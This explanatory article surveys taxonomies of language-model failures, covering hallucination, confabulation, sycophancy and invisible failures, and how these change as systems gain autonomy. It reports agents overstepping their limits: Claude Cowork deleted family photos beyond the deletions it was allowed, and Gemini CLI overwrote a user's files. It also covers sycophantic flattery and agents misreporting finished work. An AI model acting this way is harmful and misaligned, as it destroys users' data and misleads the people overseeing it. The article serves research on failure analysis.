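# Taxonomies of failure modes in language models and how they change with autonomy

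## What counts as a failure mode, and what is autonomy?

A language model is a program that generates text after learning from very large amounts of it. A failure mode is a recurring kind of mistake that researchers have named, such as making an unsupported false claim, dropping an instruction, or calling the wrong piece of software. A taxonomy is a set of failure modes with definitions and rules for assigning cases to them. Some taxonomies describe chat systems, in which a person reads each text reply and decides what to do with it. Others describe agents, which pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools (programs that search the web, run code or move files) and reading the results. Whether agents fail in new ways, or in the old ways with larger effects, is an open question that is difficult partly because of the terminology.

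In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop. He had given it permission to delete temporary Office files, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent's script then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos. The agent's message afterwards described the folder as "what it thought was a separate empty folder". The photos were in neither the computer's trash nor iCloud, as Landymore reported in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, and Davidov got them back only because Apple's support staff knew of a feature that restores an earlier backup. The story rests on Davidov's posts and a screenshot, and the AI Incident Database lists it as an allegation in *Incident 1441*.

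Suppose Davidov had instead pasted a list of folders into a chat system, and it had made the same wrong assumption. It would have replied that one folder looked empty and could be deleted. He might have followed that advice without opening the folder, but he would have had a chance to check, and dragging the folder to the trash by hand would have left a copy there. The agent's process gave him no such chance before the deletion. Anthropic's *Organize files by what's in them*, a guide for Cowork users, describes the usual sequence: the user grants access to a folder, the agent scans and sorts the files while showing its progress, and a summary of the changes follows. Any deletion therefore happens before the user reads the summary.

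### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech lumps together as "mistakes". A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. Many errors never become failures, because a check catches them or the system overwrites the wrong value or never needs it.

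Another file-moving accident shows a fault, an error and a failure in sequence. In July 2025, Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs in the command line, tried to create a folder, but the command failed. The agent continued as if the folder existed, and its next commands overwrote all but one of the user's files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. The fault was misreading the failed command, the error was the resulting false assumption that the folder existed, and the failure was the loss of the files. Before moving any files, the agent could have caught the error and prevented the failure by listing the directory.

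Avižienis and colleagues add that the failure of one component acts as a fault in whatever depends on it. Whether something counts as a failure therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A chat system's service is its reply, so the false sentence "this folder is empty" is itself a failure, delivered to a person who may or may not act on it. If an agent is asked to tidy a desktop, its service is the tidy desktop. The same sentence is then an error inside the system, and possibly nobody ever reads it. A study that counts false statements in both systems would be comparing failures with errors.

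People can sometimes disagree about what counts as correct service, too. Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure against what the system is for, even where the written specification omits it, and they concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". Davidov, for instance, had approved some deletions. A usable definition for language models therefore has to cover both what the user asked for and what the user allowed, because an agent can finish a task in a way the user prohibited.

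The system that fails also includes more than the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that builds the model's context, calls the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. Some people call the harness a "scaffold", and Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) in response to confusion over the two words. The harness can fail by itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents under one coordinating agent, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the coordinator. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

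Researchers mostly study such failures by reading the trajectory, the ordered record of one run. Formally, it is a sequence of states *x*, actions *a* and observations *o*: *x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁, and so on to the final state *x*ₜ. The agent's closing message is weak evidence about that final state. In an example from a January 2026 Anthropic engineering post, a booking agent ends its run by saying that a flight has been booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

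### Four ways to sort the same failure

A taxonomy can sort cases by symptom, by cause, by place in the process or by consequence. The deleted photos look different under each.

- **Symptom:** the agent removed files that the user wanted to keep.
- **Cause:** the annotation rules of Wang, Wen and colleagues separate fabrication (asserting something the agent never observed) from a failure to integrate (misreading or dropping an observation it did have). The right label depends on whether the agent ever listed the folder's contents, and the published accounts do not settle that.
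- **Place in the process:** the mistake may have entered while the agent was planning, while it was running commands, or while it was interpreting a result.
- **Consequence:** a grave loss on the day, and a much smaller one once the backup turned up.

Two existing schemes classify this case differently. Its entry in the AI Incident Database has the machine-assigned label "lack of capability or robustness". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, use the case to illustrate "limited visibility", since the user could not see which files the agent was removing. It is hard to call either label wrong, because the first concerns the software and the second concerns what the user could know.

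The choice of taxonomy largely determines whether autonomy appears to change the types of failure. In a taxonomy of symptoms, agents show new types almost by definition, because a chat system cannot delete a folder. In a taxonomy of causes, a wrong chat reply and a deleted folder can both result from an unchecked assumption, so the deletion is not a new type. A taxonomy based on stages of the process has categories for running commands that apply only to agents. In a taxonomy of consequences, the same assumption is more severe when an agent acts on it. Two teams could therefore read the same trajectories and disagree about whether failure types change, with each correct under its own taxonomy.

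### Autonomy as a property of the deployment

Autonomy here means how much a system does between points where a person is involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and defines five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates them with an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user's request is also the same at each level, for help with a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

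| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on demand, completes code | Plans and drives all of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the run, requests changes; may be unable to take over |
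| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or an action that needs approval | Approves or refuses, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, researches and writes the whole report, working around obstacles | Reads the logs; can switch the agent off |

A chat system is at or near level 1. Davidov's desktop was probably closest to level 4, because he approved one kind of deletion and the agent could then carry out a different kind without further approval. Feng and colleagues anticipate this weakness, noting that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

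Feng and colleagues address developers, but users also set the level of autonomy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has settings for when and how often it checks back before acting, and some programmers choose fewer checks to save time, according to Fortune (2026). Autonomy is therefore best treated as a property of the deployment, which includes the model, its harness, its permissions and the person watching it. Describing a model as "highly autonomous" leaves out most of these factors.

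Scales of this kind are old. The history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) starts with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment and includes the levels used for self-driving cars. The levels on different scales do not correspond, even when they have similar names. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five user roles of Feng and colleagues with a scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead. In Morris's scale, "AI as a consultant" acts only when a human calls on it, whereas in Feng's "user as a consultant" level, the agent leads. A result about "consultant-level" systems is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale it uses.

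### What tends to change along with autonomy

Three other variables often move when autonomy does, and a study that changes several at once cannot credit the result to any of them.

Access to tools is the property easiest to confuse with autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe a highly autonomous agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools has little autonomy if it asks for feedback before it acts. Capability, meaning how well the system performs a task, is also distinct from autonomy. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

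Horizon is the number of dependent steps a task needs. Wang, Wen and colleagues distinguish this from the number of steps a run actually takes, because repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Long runs will therefore contain more errors than short ones partly because errors made them longer.

Time is also an unreliable measure of autonomy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted turns in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. As Anthropic points out in the same report, METR's estimate measures a task's difficulty in human working time, not how long the model runs.

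In ordinary use, these variables tend to change together. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Comparing failures in August with failures in December would therefore not separate the effect of a more successful system from the effect of less supervision. Collections of real incidents have a similar problem, because their high-autonomy cases are mostly recent and so involve newer systems.

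The test for autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose also depends on capability. They suggest running an agent on a benchmark with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes a set threshold. The involvement it needed determines its level. A better model would need less help and so get a higher level with no change in design, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the level is a choice. For comparing failures, it seems cleaner to record the role the user actually had during the run.

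### Three kinds of shift

"Failures change with autonomy" can mean three things. New types may appear, the proportions of existing types may change, or the same types may take a different form.

To show that a new type of failure exists, one needs an example at high autonomy that no existing definition covers. The chance of finding one depends heavily on how broad the definitions are. A category as broad as "did something the user did not want" covers any agent failure, while a category written for sentences in a chat reply misses most of them.

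Measuring how the proportions of different failures change requires counting them under one fixed taxonomy, and even then shares can mislead. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 60 unsupported statements and 40 wrong tool calls in 1,000 runs. Over the same number of runs, a better model makes half as many unsupported statements but just as many wrong tool calls. Wrong tool calls rise from 40% to 57% of failures, though they are no more common. A study should therefore report both rates per run and shares of all failures.

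When a failure changes in form, it stays in the same category, but the change affects who notices it, how far it spreads and whether anyone can undo it. The folder example is a change in form if one sorts failures by cause. Wang, Zhu and colleagues favour this reading, based on reported incidents. It is also the hardest of the three to test, because form has no natural unit to count.

### Checking that the labels hold

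All three comparisons assume that different people would give the same trace the same label. The usual check is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two annotators for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators read 100 traces, agree on 90 of them, and each mark 10 as failures. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would both choose "failure" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "no failure" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

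That is much lower than "90% agreement" suggests. The annotators agree that 85 traces have no failure and that 5 have one, and each flagged 5 more that the other passed. Both would report a failure rate of 10%, but they agree on only a third of the traces that either of them flagged. If each had marked 50 traces as failures, the same 90% agreement would have given a chance agreement of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.8. Rare failure modes are therefore hard to label reliably even when raw agreement is high, and published kappas for failure labels vary a good deal.

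## How are the failures of chat systems classified?

The older classifications cover only hallucination, meaning output that isn't supported by the model's input or by fact. They grew out of work on programs that summarise or translate text. Newer classifications cover the whole conversation, including what the user wanted and whether the user noticed anything wrong.

### Classifications of hallucination

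A program's summary of an article is judged against that article. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the article. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the FDA, the American drug regulator, rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article reports that the FDA approved it in 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the article neither supports nor refutes. The addition may even be true, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) points out. For instance, a summary could correctly name the vaccine's manufacturer when the article never mentions it.

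These labels fit chat systems poorly, because people often ask a question without supplying any text to check the answer against. *Through the Lens of Core Competency* (2023) cites an early analysis of ChatGPT that found hardly any intrinsic hallucinations, and concludes that untrue claims about the world are the greater concern. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) therefore proposes dividing hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness instead.

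*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a factuality hallucination as any false claim about the world, whatever the input, and a faithfulness hallucination as any output inconsistent with the input, whether or not it is true. "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885" is a factuality hallucination because there was no such animal. A summary that silently corrects a wrong date in its source is unfaithful but true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also counts replies that violate the user's instructions or contradict themselves as faithfulness hallucinations.

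*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this division confuses the source of an error (misreading the input, or not knowing the world) with the criterion for judging it (consistency, or correctness). It returns to the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defines the second by the training data, so some cases are classified differently than under the earlier definitions. HalluLens, a set of hallucination tests, does something similar. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), HalluLens calls a response intrinsic if it is not supported by the information provided with the request, and extrinsic if it is not supported by knowledge the model should have met in training.

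| Output | Contradicts or adds to the source | False about the world or unfaithful to the input | HalluLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A summary says the FDA rejected the vaccine; the article says it approved it | Intrinsic | Both | Intrinsic |
| A summary correctly names the manufacturer; the article does not | Extrinsic | True; unfaithful only if every claim needs support in the source | Intrinsic |
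| An answer with no source describes the Parisian Tiger | Extrinsic | False about the world | Extrinsic |

A count of extrinsic hallucinations from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore measure different things, even if both teams labelled carefully.

### What a check on statements misses

Assigning any of these labels means comparing a statement with a standard. A reply can meet every standard and still be of little use to the person who asked. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, describe a request for 75 words of directions for a teacher leading the first meeting of a school's "professional learning community". The model's directions were to welcome the members, run an icebreaker and establish guidelines. They exceeded the word limit, and the model had not asked which grade or subject the group was for. Potts and Sudhof found no gap in the model's knowledge,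 but it had written something plausible without finding out what would be useful.

In ordinary use, chat systems may misread requests more often than they make false statements. *MonitrLLM* (2026) coded 194 conversations alongside users' notes on how they turned out, and found failures in 45. Misinterpretation appeared in 15 of the 45 and factual errors in 7. Users rated the misread conversations lower, at 2.80 on average against 3.57 for those with factual errors. These counts are small, and users' notes probably understate factual errors because users can spot a misread request more easily than a false statement.

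Complaints about voice systems have the same bias, but they also include many failures that a taxonomy of false statements would miss. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 cases of dissatisfaction with audio models into 25 categories. Failure to carry out the task accounted for 23.7% and misunderstood intent for 13.2%.

Drift is missing from the older schemes for another reason. A conversation can wander away from the user's goal even when each reply is accurate and follows from the one before, so the failure appears only in the sequence of replies. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their students, includes "off-task drift" among its 29 codes. It places the code under "factual" failures, a misleading name for a category that covers both incorrect content and bots that overstep the limits of the teacher's prompt. A separate group of codes covers bots that misread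 a student's level, errors or request.

### Sycophancy as a failure class

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them rather than be accurate. It overlaps with hallucination when a user states a false belief and the model endorses it. But if someone shares a mediocre poem and the model calls it superb, there is no fact to check. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) was an attempt to measure sycophancy in such cases, using ratings by people and by language models. One of its three facets, excitement, was associated with positive perceptions of the AI, while obsequiousness was not. The scale therefore includes some behaviour that users like, and it is debatable whether everything it measures counts as failure.

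*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a separate class of failure, on the boundary between getting along with the user and being truthful. An annotator first applies a three-condition rule to decide whether a response is sycophantic. If it is, the annotator classifies it by what the model is aligning with, how the response accommodates the user, and how severe the effects are. The taxonomy therefore combines several ways of sorting failures, including by consequence, that other taxonomies use one at a time.

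A simpler scheme, which *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) takes from Ye and colleagues, classifies sycophancy by whether the model favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. Telling users that they are brilliant explicitly favours the person, while answering a loaded question without challenging its premise implicitly favours the position. *Sycophantic Praise* also cites evidence that agreement and praise have separable mechanisms inside language models. If so, sycophancy is at least two failure modes when classified by cause. Experts agree fairly well that unwarranted praise is sycophancy, but they disagree about many other behaviours.

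### Eight archetypes of invisible failure

Potts and Sudhof classify whole conversations and ask whether the user gave any sign of trouble. Their data come from WildChat, a public collection of 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT, mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and in return let the project publish their chats without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and chats marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random.

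Researchers developed the categories by reading transcripts, but language models labelled the conversations. Three models tagged each conversation with signals, such as the AI contradicting itself or the user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then assigned the final labels from a short report of those tags, without access to the conversation. The researchers chose this procedure because it gave the highest agreement between models.

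Opus 4.6 found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. In 49,368 of these (79%) the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that something went wrong. Failures were visible in 7,632 (12%) and mixed in 5,557 (9%). The invisible and mixed failures fall into eight archetypes, and one conversation can have several.

| Archetype | What happens | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The walkaway | The conversation ends with the goal unmet, and the user leaves without saying so | The most common; more than 7,632 conversations |
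| The silent mismatch | The AI pursues a different goal from the user's, plausibly enough that nobody remarks on it | More than 7,632 |
| The confidence trap | The AI states something false with unwarranted certainty, and the user accepts it | More than 7,632 |
| The drift | The conversation loses its connection to the original goal, gradually or suddenly | Less common than the three above |
| The partial recovery | The AI or the user notices a failure and corrects course, but part of the goal remains unmet | Less common than the top three |
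| The contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging the change | Infrequent |
| The death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the AI keeps producing much the same output | Infrequent |
| The mystery failure | The goal is unmet, and no other archetype explains why | 10 conversations |

In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT which American city had the most gun murders in 2019. It answered Baltimore, with 348 homicides. Asked about Chicago, it gave 492. When the user asked which city had the most homicides, it answered Chicago without mentioning its first answer. Potts and Sudhof label this both a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel, two archetypes that occur together more often than chance would predict. A classification of hallucinations could include the false claim about Baltimore, but labeling single statements would not capture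 the unacknowledged reversal.

The type of failure also varies with the subject of the conversation. Visible failures are most strongly associated with software development, where results are easy to verify and many users are experts. The silent mismatch is associated with creative writing.

The 79% figure probably overstates how often people let a failure pass when they have a chance to respond. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message and had no later turn in which to object, so any failure was almost certain to count as invisible. Among conversations with several turns, the invisible share falls to 50%, which is probably the better estimate.

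The archetypes are also less specific to invisible failures than their name suggests. Potts and Sudhof report that all 7,632 visible failures had received at least one archetype label too, so a confident falsehood, for example, can evidently be recognised whether or not the user protests. They set those labels aside to avoid inflating the count of invisible failures.

The overall failure rate of 63% is harder to interpret. The same procedure found failures in 41.7% of a subsample of single-turn conversations. If that rate held for all single-turn conversations, nearly all of the longer ones would have to contain a failure to bring the total to 63%. Perhaps long chats with 2023 models almost always contained a failure, but the label may also include defects that few users would mind. *MonitrLLM*, which had the users' own accounts, found failures in only 23% of a much smaller and more recent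 set.

The visibility of failures also varies with the user's skill. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 by the user's skill with AI. The most skilled users encountered failures in 64% of conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled, partly because skilled users brought harder tasks. But only 22.1% of the failures the most skilled users encountered were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least skilled.

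Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. A language model rated users' skill from the transcript, counting repeated refinement of the AI's output as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. Someone who objects to a bad reply is therefore more likely to be rated as skilled, and the same objection makes the failure visible. The relationship remains after controlling for conversation length and task complexity, but those controls cannot remove the overlap between the two labels.

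### Do newer models fail in the same ways?

The models behind WildChat are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof built a second dataset, Future-2K. They took 2,000 single-turn requests from their sample and had four newer models answer them: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 then labelled the new replies by the same procedure. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models. The vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible, and the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap were still by far the most common archetypes.

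A large fall in the failure rate is plausible, but its exact size depends on the annotator. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 could reliably detect failures in the old conversations because it was much more capable than the models that produced them. In Future-2K, it graded its own replies and those of comparable models, so it would miss any mistake it could not recognise.

The persistence of invisible failures is much weaker evidence, because the design nearly guarantees it. No user read the new replies, so nobody could complain about them. Every inadequate reply in a single-turn dataset also fits the definition of a walkaway, which is an unmet goal with no complaint and no further message. The confidence trap requires acceptance, which had to be inferred from silence. The drift, the death spiral, the contradiction unravel and the partial recovery had almost no chance to appear in one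 turn. Future-2K does suggest that confident falsehoods and off-target answers were still prominent among the remaining failures.

The follow-up on user skill is a better test of stability because it includes real conversations of any length up to July 2025. Potts and Sudhof report that its distribution of archetypes qualitatively matches the earlier one. However, the newest model it covers is GPT-4.1-mini, and it reuses conversations from the first study for the months up to October 2023.

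In finer categories, the mix of failures in Future-2K did change. The table compares the signals that the annotating models found in the original replies with those they found in Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to the same 2,000 requests.

| Signal | Original replies | Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drifts off topic | 74 | 0 |
| Conversation stalls | 167 | 8 |
| Generates without clarifying | 790 | 434 |
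| Makes a silent assumption | 316 | 199 |
| Delivers more than the user asked for | 344 | 558 |

Off-topic replies disappeared, while excessive replies rose by 62%. A taxonomy with eight broad archetypes can look stable across models even when the behaviour within each archetype changes.

Potts and Sudhof distinguish what a model knows from how it interacts, and so expect some archetypes to last. In their example, a user asked whether a newly hired employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. The reply explained Sweden's 480-day system but, by their account, left out a minimum period of employment. A better model might know the rule and still give overconfident legal advice on some other point. They also expect models to keep answering without asking for clarification, which they attribute to habits acquired in training. The table supports this only in part, since that signal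 fell by 45% but still appeared in more than a fifth of Sonnet's replies.

The requests date from 2023 and 2024, and people may now ask for different things. The new models also answered through an API, with only a one-line instruction to be helpful, rather than through the products people use.

### Which archetypes could be observed with no one reading?

The labels "visible" and "invisible" describe the user's behaviour. If nobody reads the replies, every failure becomes invisible, even though the model has not changed. Comparing invisible-failure rates between a chat system and an unattended agent would therefore mostly measure the difference in how closely people watched them.

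The contradiction unravel and the drift carry over most easily. An annotator can detect both from the record alone, by comparing one statement with another or a late step with the original request. The silent mismatch is harder to detect because the annotator must know what the user meant. Sometimes the request makes that clear, but the coders for *MonitrLLM* could recognize most failures only by reading the transcript alongside the user's note.

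In the confidence trap, a model confidently makes a false claim and the user accepts it. Only the acceptance depends on the user, since a fact-checker can establish that the claim is false. When a model runs unattended, the nearest equivalent to acceptance is a later step that relies on the claim, as when Gemini CLI moved files into a folder that did not exist.

The death spiral requires feedback that the model fails to use, but the feedback doesn't have to come from a person. Potts and Sudhof count a pasted error message as user correction, so an error message straight from a tool could play the same role. A partial recovery is observable too, as long as the model notices the problem itself.

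The walkaway has no such substitute, since it consists of a person giving up. Without the person, only an unfinished task remains, and finding it requires checking the final result. Identifying a mystery failure requires the same check, followed by a search that finds no cause.

An agent can be sycophantic even when nobody is watching it work, because the request may contain the user's opinion. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to confirm that a particular file is causing a bug, and the agent says it is without testing it. The agent may be deferring to the programmer or making an ordinary unsupported claim. An annotator could try to tell which by rerunning the task with the programmer's suspicion removed from the request.

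## What is confabulation, and what form does it take when a model acts?

Confabulation here means an unsupported statement that a model produces fluently and presents as fact. The word comes from neurology. Some people with brain damage, especially damage affecting memory, give false accounts of their past without meaning to deceive, and they usually stay confident when shown contrary evidence.

*LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) makes an early case for borrowing the word "confabulate", comparing a language model to an amnesic patient who invents a plausible story about an event instead of admitting ignorance. A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a chat system that makes up a reference isn't perceiving anything. In letters covered in AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, one doctor gives the citing of non-existent references as an example of confabulation,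 and another agrees that the term "hallucination" is stigmatising and "should be abandoned".

NIST, the US standards agency, lists confabulation among twelve risks in the generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It defines confabulation as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false, and includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts something the model said earlier. ChatGPT's unacknowledged switch from Baltimore to Chicago would therefore count, and so would a summary that misreports its article. Used this broadly, "confabulation" is close to a synonym for "hallucination". In a footnote, NIST mentions the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to machines, but it doesn't apply the complaint to "confabulation", which attributes them just as much.

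### Narrowing the word to arbitrary answers

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulation much more narrowly, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The definition excludes misconceptions that a model repeats consistently because they were in its training data, falsehoods told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues regard these as different mechanisms with similar symptoms.

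The narrower definition makes confabulation measurable without knowing the right answer. The measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps. The question about sotorasib serves as an example here, with invented counts.

1. **Sample.** Ask the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. **Group by meaning.** A second language model checks whether each answer, read together with the question, implies another answer and the reverse. "KRAS G12C" and "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" imply each other, so they go in one group. Say that six answers mean G12C, three mean G12D and one names a different protein, EGFR.
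3. **Compute the entropy over the groups.** The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over them: 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The result would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all meant different things. Grouping the answers by meaning is important because the same calculation on distinct wordings would also give 2.30 for a model that named the right target ten times in ten different sentences.

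This "discrete" version only counts answers, while the main version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the words. The two performed about equally well. Both scores describe the question more than any one answer. In the example, six of the ten answers are correct, but a user who received one of them would get the same warning as a user who was told G12D.

Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step separated these answers, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

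Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They withheld the passages that normally accompany some of the questions, because with the passages the models made too few errors to study. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

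The test measured how well the method detected wrong answers of every kind, since nobody had labelled the arbitrary ones separately. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call the result a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations were a main kind of error, because a method suited only to arbitrary errors outperformed methods that can also detect other kinds. That seems reasonable for the models they used, the largest of which in this test was a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, but it doesn't follow for newer models.

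### How the method stands now

Semantic entropy is now a standard baseline, but often a weak one. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66 across four models. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a single answer's wording was to the model and takes much less compute, scored 0.67 to 0.76. On a dataset of tool calls, semantic entropy scored 0.60 and 0.63 for two Llama models, while a classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.93 and 0.86.

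The lower score that Li and colleagues report can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.79, because they drew five samples per question instead of ten, used other models, and included multiple-choice questions and questions with a passage attached. But methods that need less computation did better under the same conditions, so the extra sampling is hard to justify for general error detection.

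Several later methods try to fix weaknesses in semantic entropy. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists two: a small sample can miss some meanings, and sorting answers into separate groups ignores that some meanings are closer than others. Newer variants estimate the missing meanings or use graded similarity. Other methods avoid repeated sampling. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that aim to get a similar signal with less computation, and in the comparison by Li and colleagues, one such probe roughly matched or beat semantic entropy on question answering for all four models. None of these methods helps much with an error that a model repeats confidently every time, which *From Tokens to Semantics* still describes as difficult to identify.

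### The opposite definition

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" only for such persistent errors. This is nearly the opposite of the 2024 paper's definition, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

Kim and colleagues classify a model's wrong answers by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, none of which adds a hint. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, but the model says at some point that it is unsure, they count the case as expressed uncertainty. If the model is wrong under every variant and never hedges, they call the error a confabulation. They argue that this definition is closer to the clinical sense, in which the memory is missing or out of reach.

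The table applies the two definitions to four invented sets of ten answers to the sotorasib question. In these examples, the first answer in each of the last three sets is wrong, the model never hedges, and rewording the question gives the same pattern.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All G12C (correct), in different words | 0 | No error | No error |
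| Six G12C, three G12D, one EGFR | 0.90 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| All G12D | 0 | Consistent error, not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Ten different wrong targets | 2.30 | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The two senses agree on an error only in the last row. NIST's definition would cover the wrong answers in every row. Both senses are in current use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulations as "arbitrary or mutually inconsistent" answers, as the 2024 paper does. A reported confabulation rate therefore can't be interpreted without the definition used.

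The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of error respond to different remedies. Across seven uncertainty-based detectors, the associated corrections fixed about 30% of the flagged semantic illusions and about 4% of the confabulations. The confabulation label also depends on how many rewordings are tried. One more rewording may produce the right answer, so Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound. They found that labels stabilized after about ten rewordings, with a kappa of about 0.8 against labels from the full set of 30.

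When their instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors made by two mid-sized models were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most of the persistent errors, the model would hedge if the instructions allowed it. The uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the few that remained.

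### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation

Reasoning before answering may also change whether a model refuses or confabulates. *The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, borrows a distinction from Michael Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulation is confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked confabulation is a briefer wrong answer to a direct question.

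The paper turns three features of the clinical description into measurements:

- **Confidence of delivery:** entropy over the model's word choices, with low entropy taken as confidence.
- **Narrative scaffolding:** an elaboration ratio, for how much the model builds around its answer.
- **Failed self-monitoring:** the gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence.

These sort responses into six categories. On 50 examples that people had labelled by hand, the automatic labels reached a kappa of 0.71.

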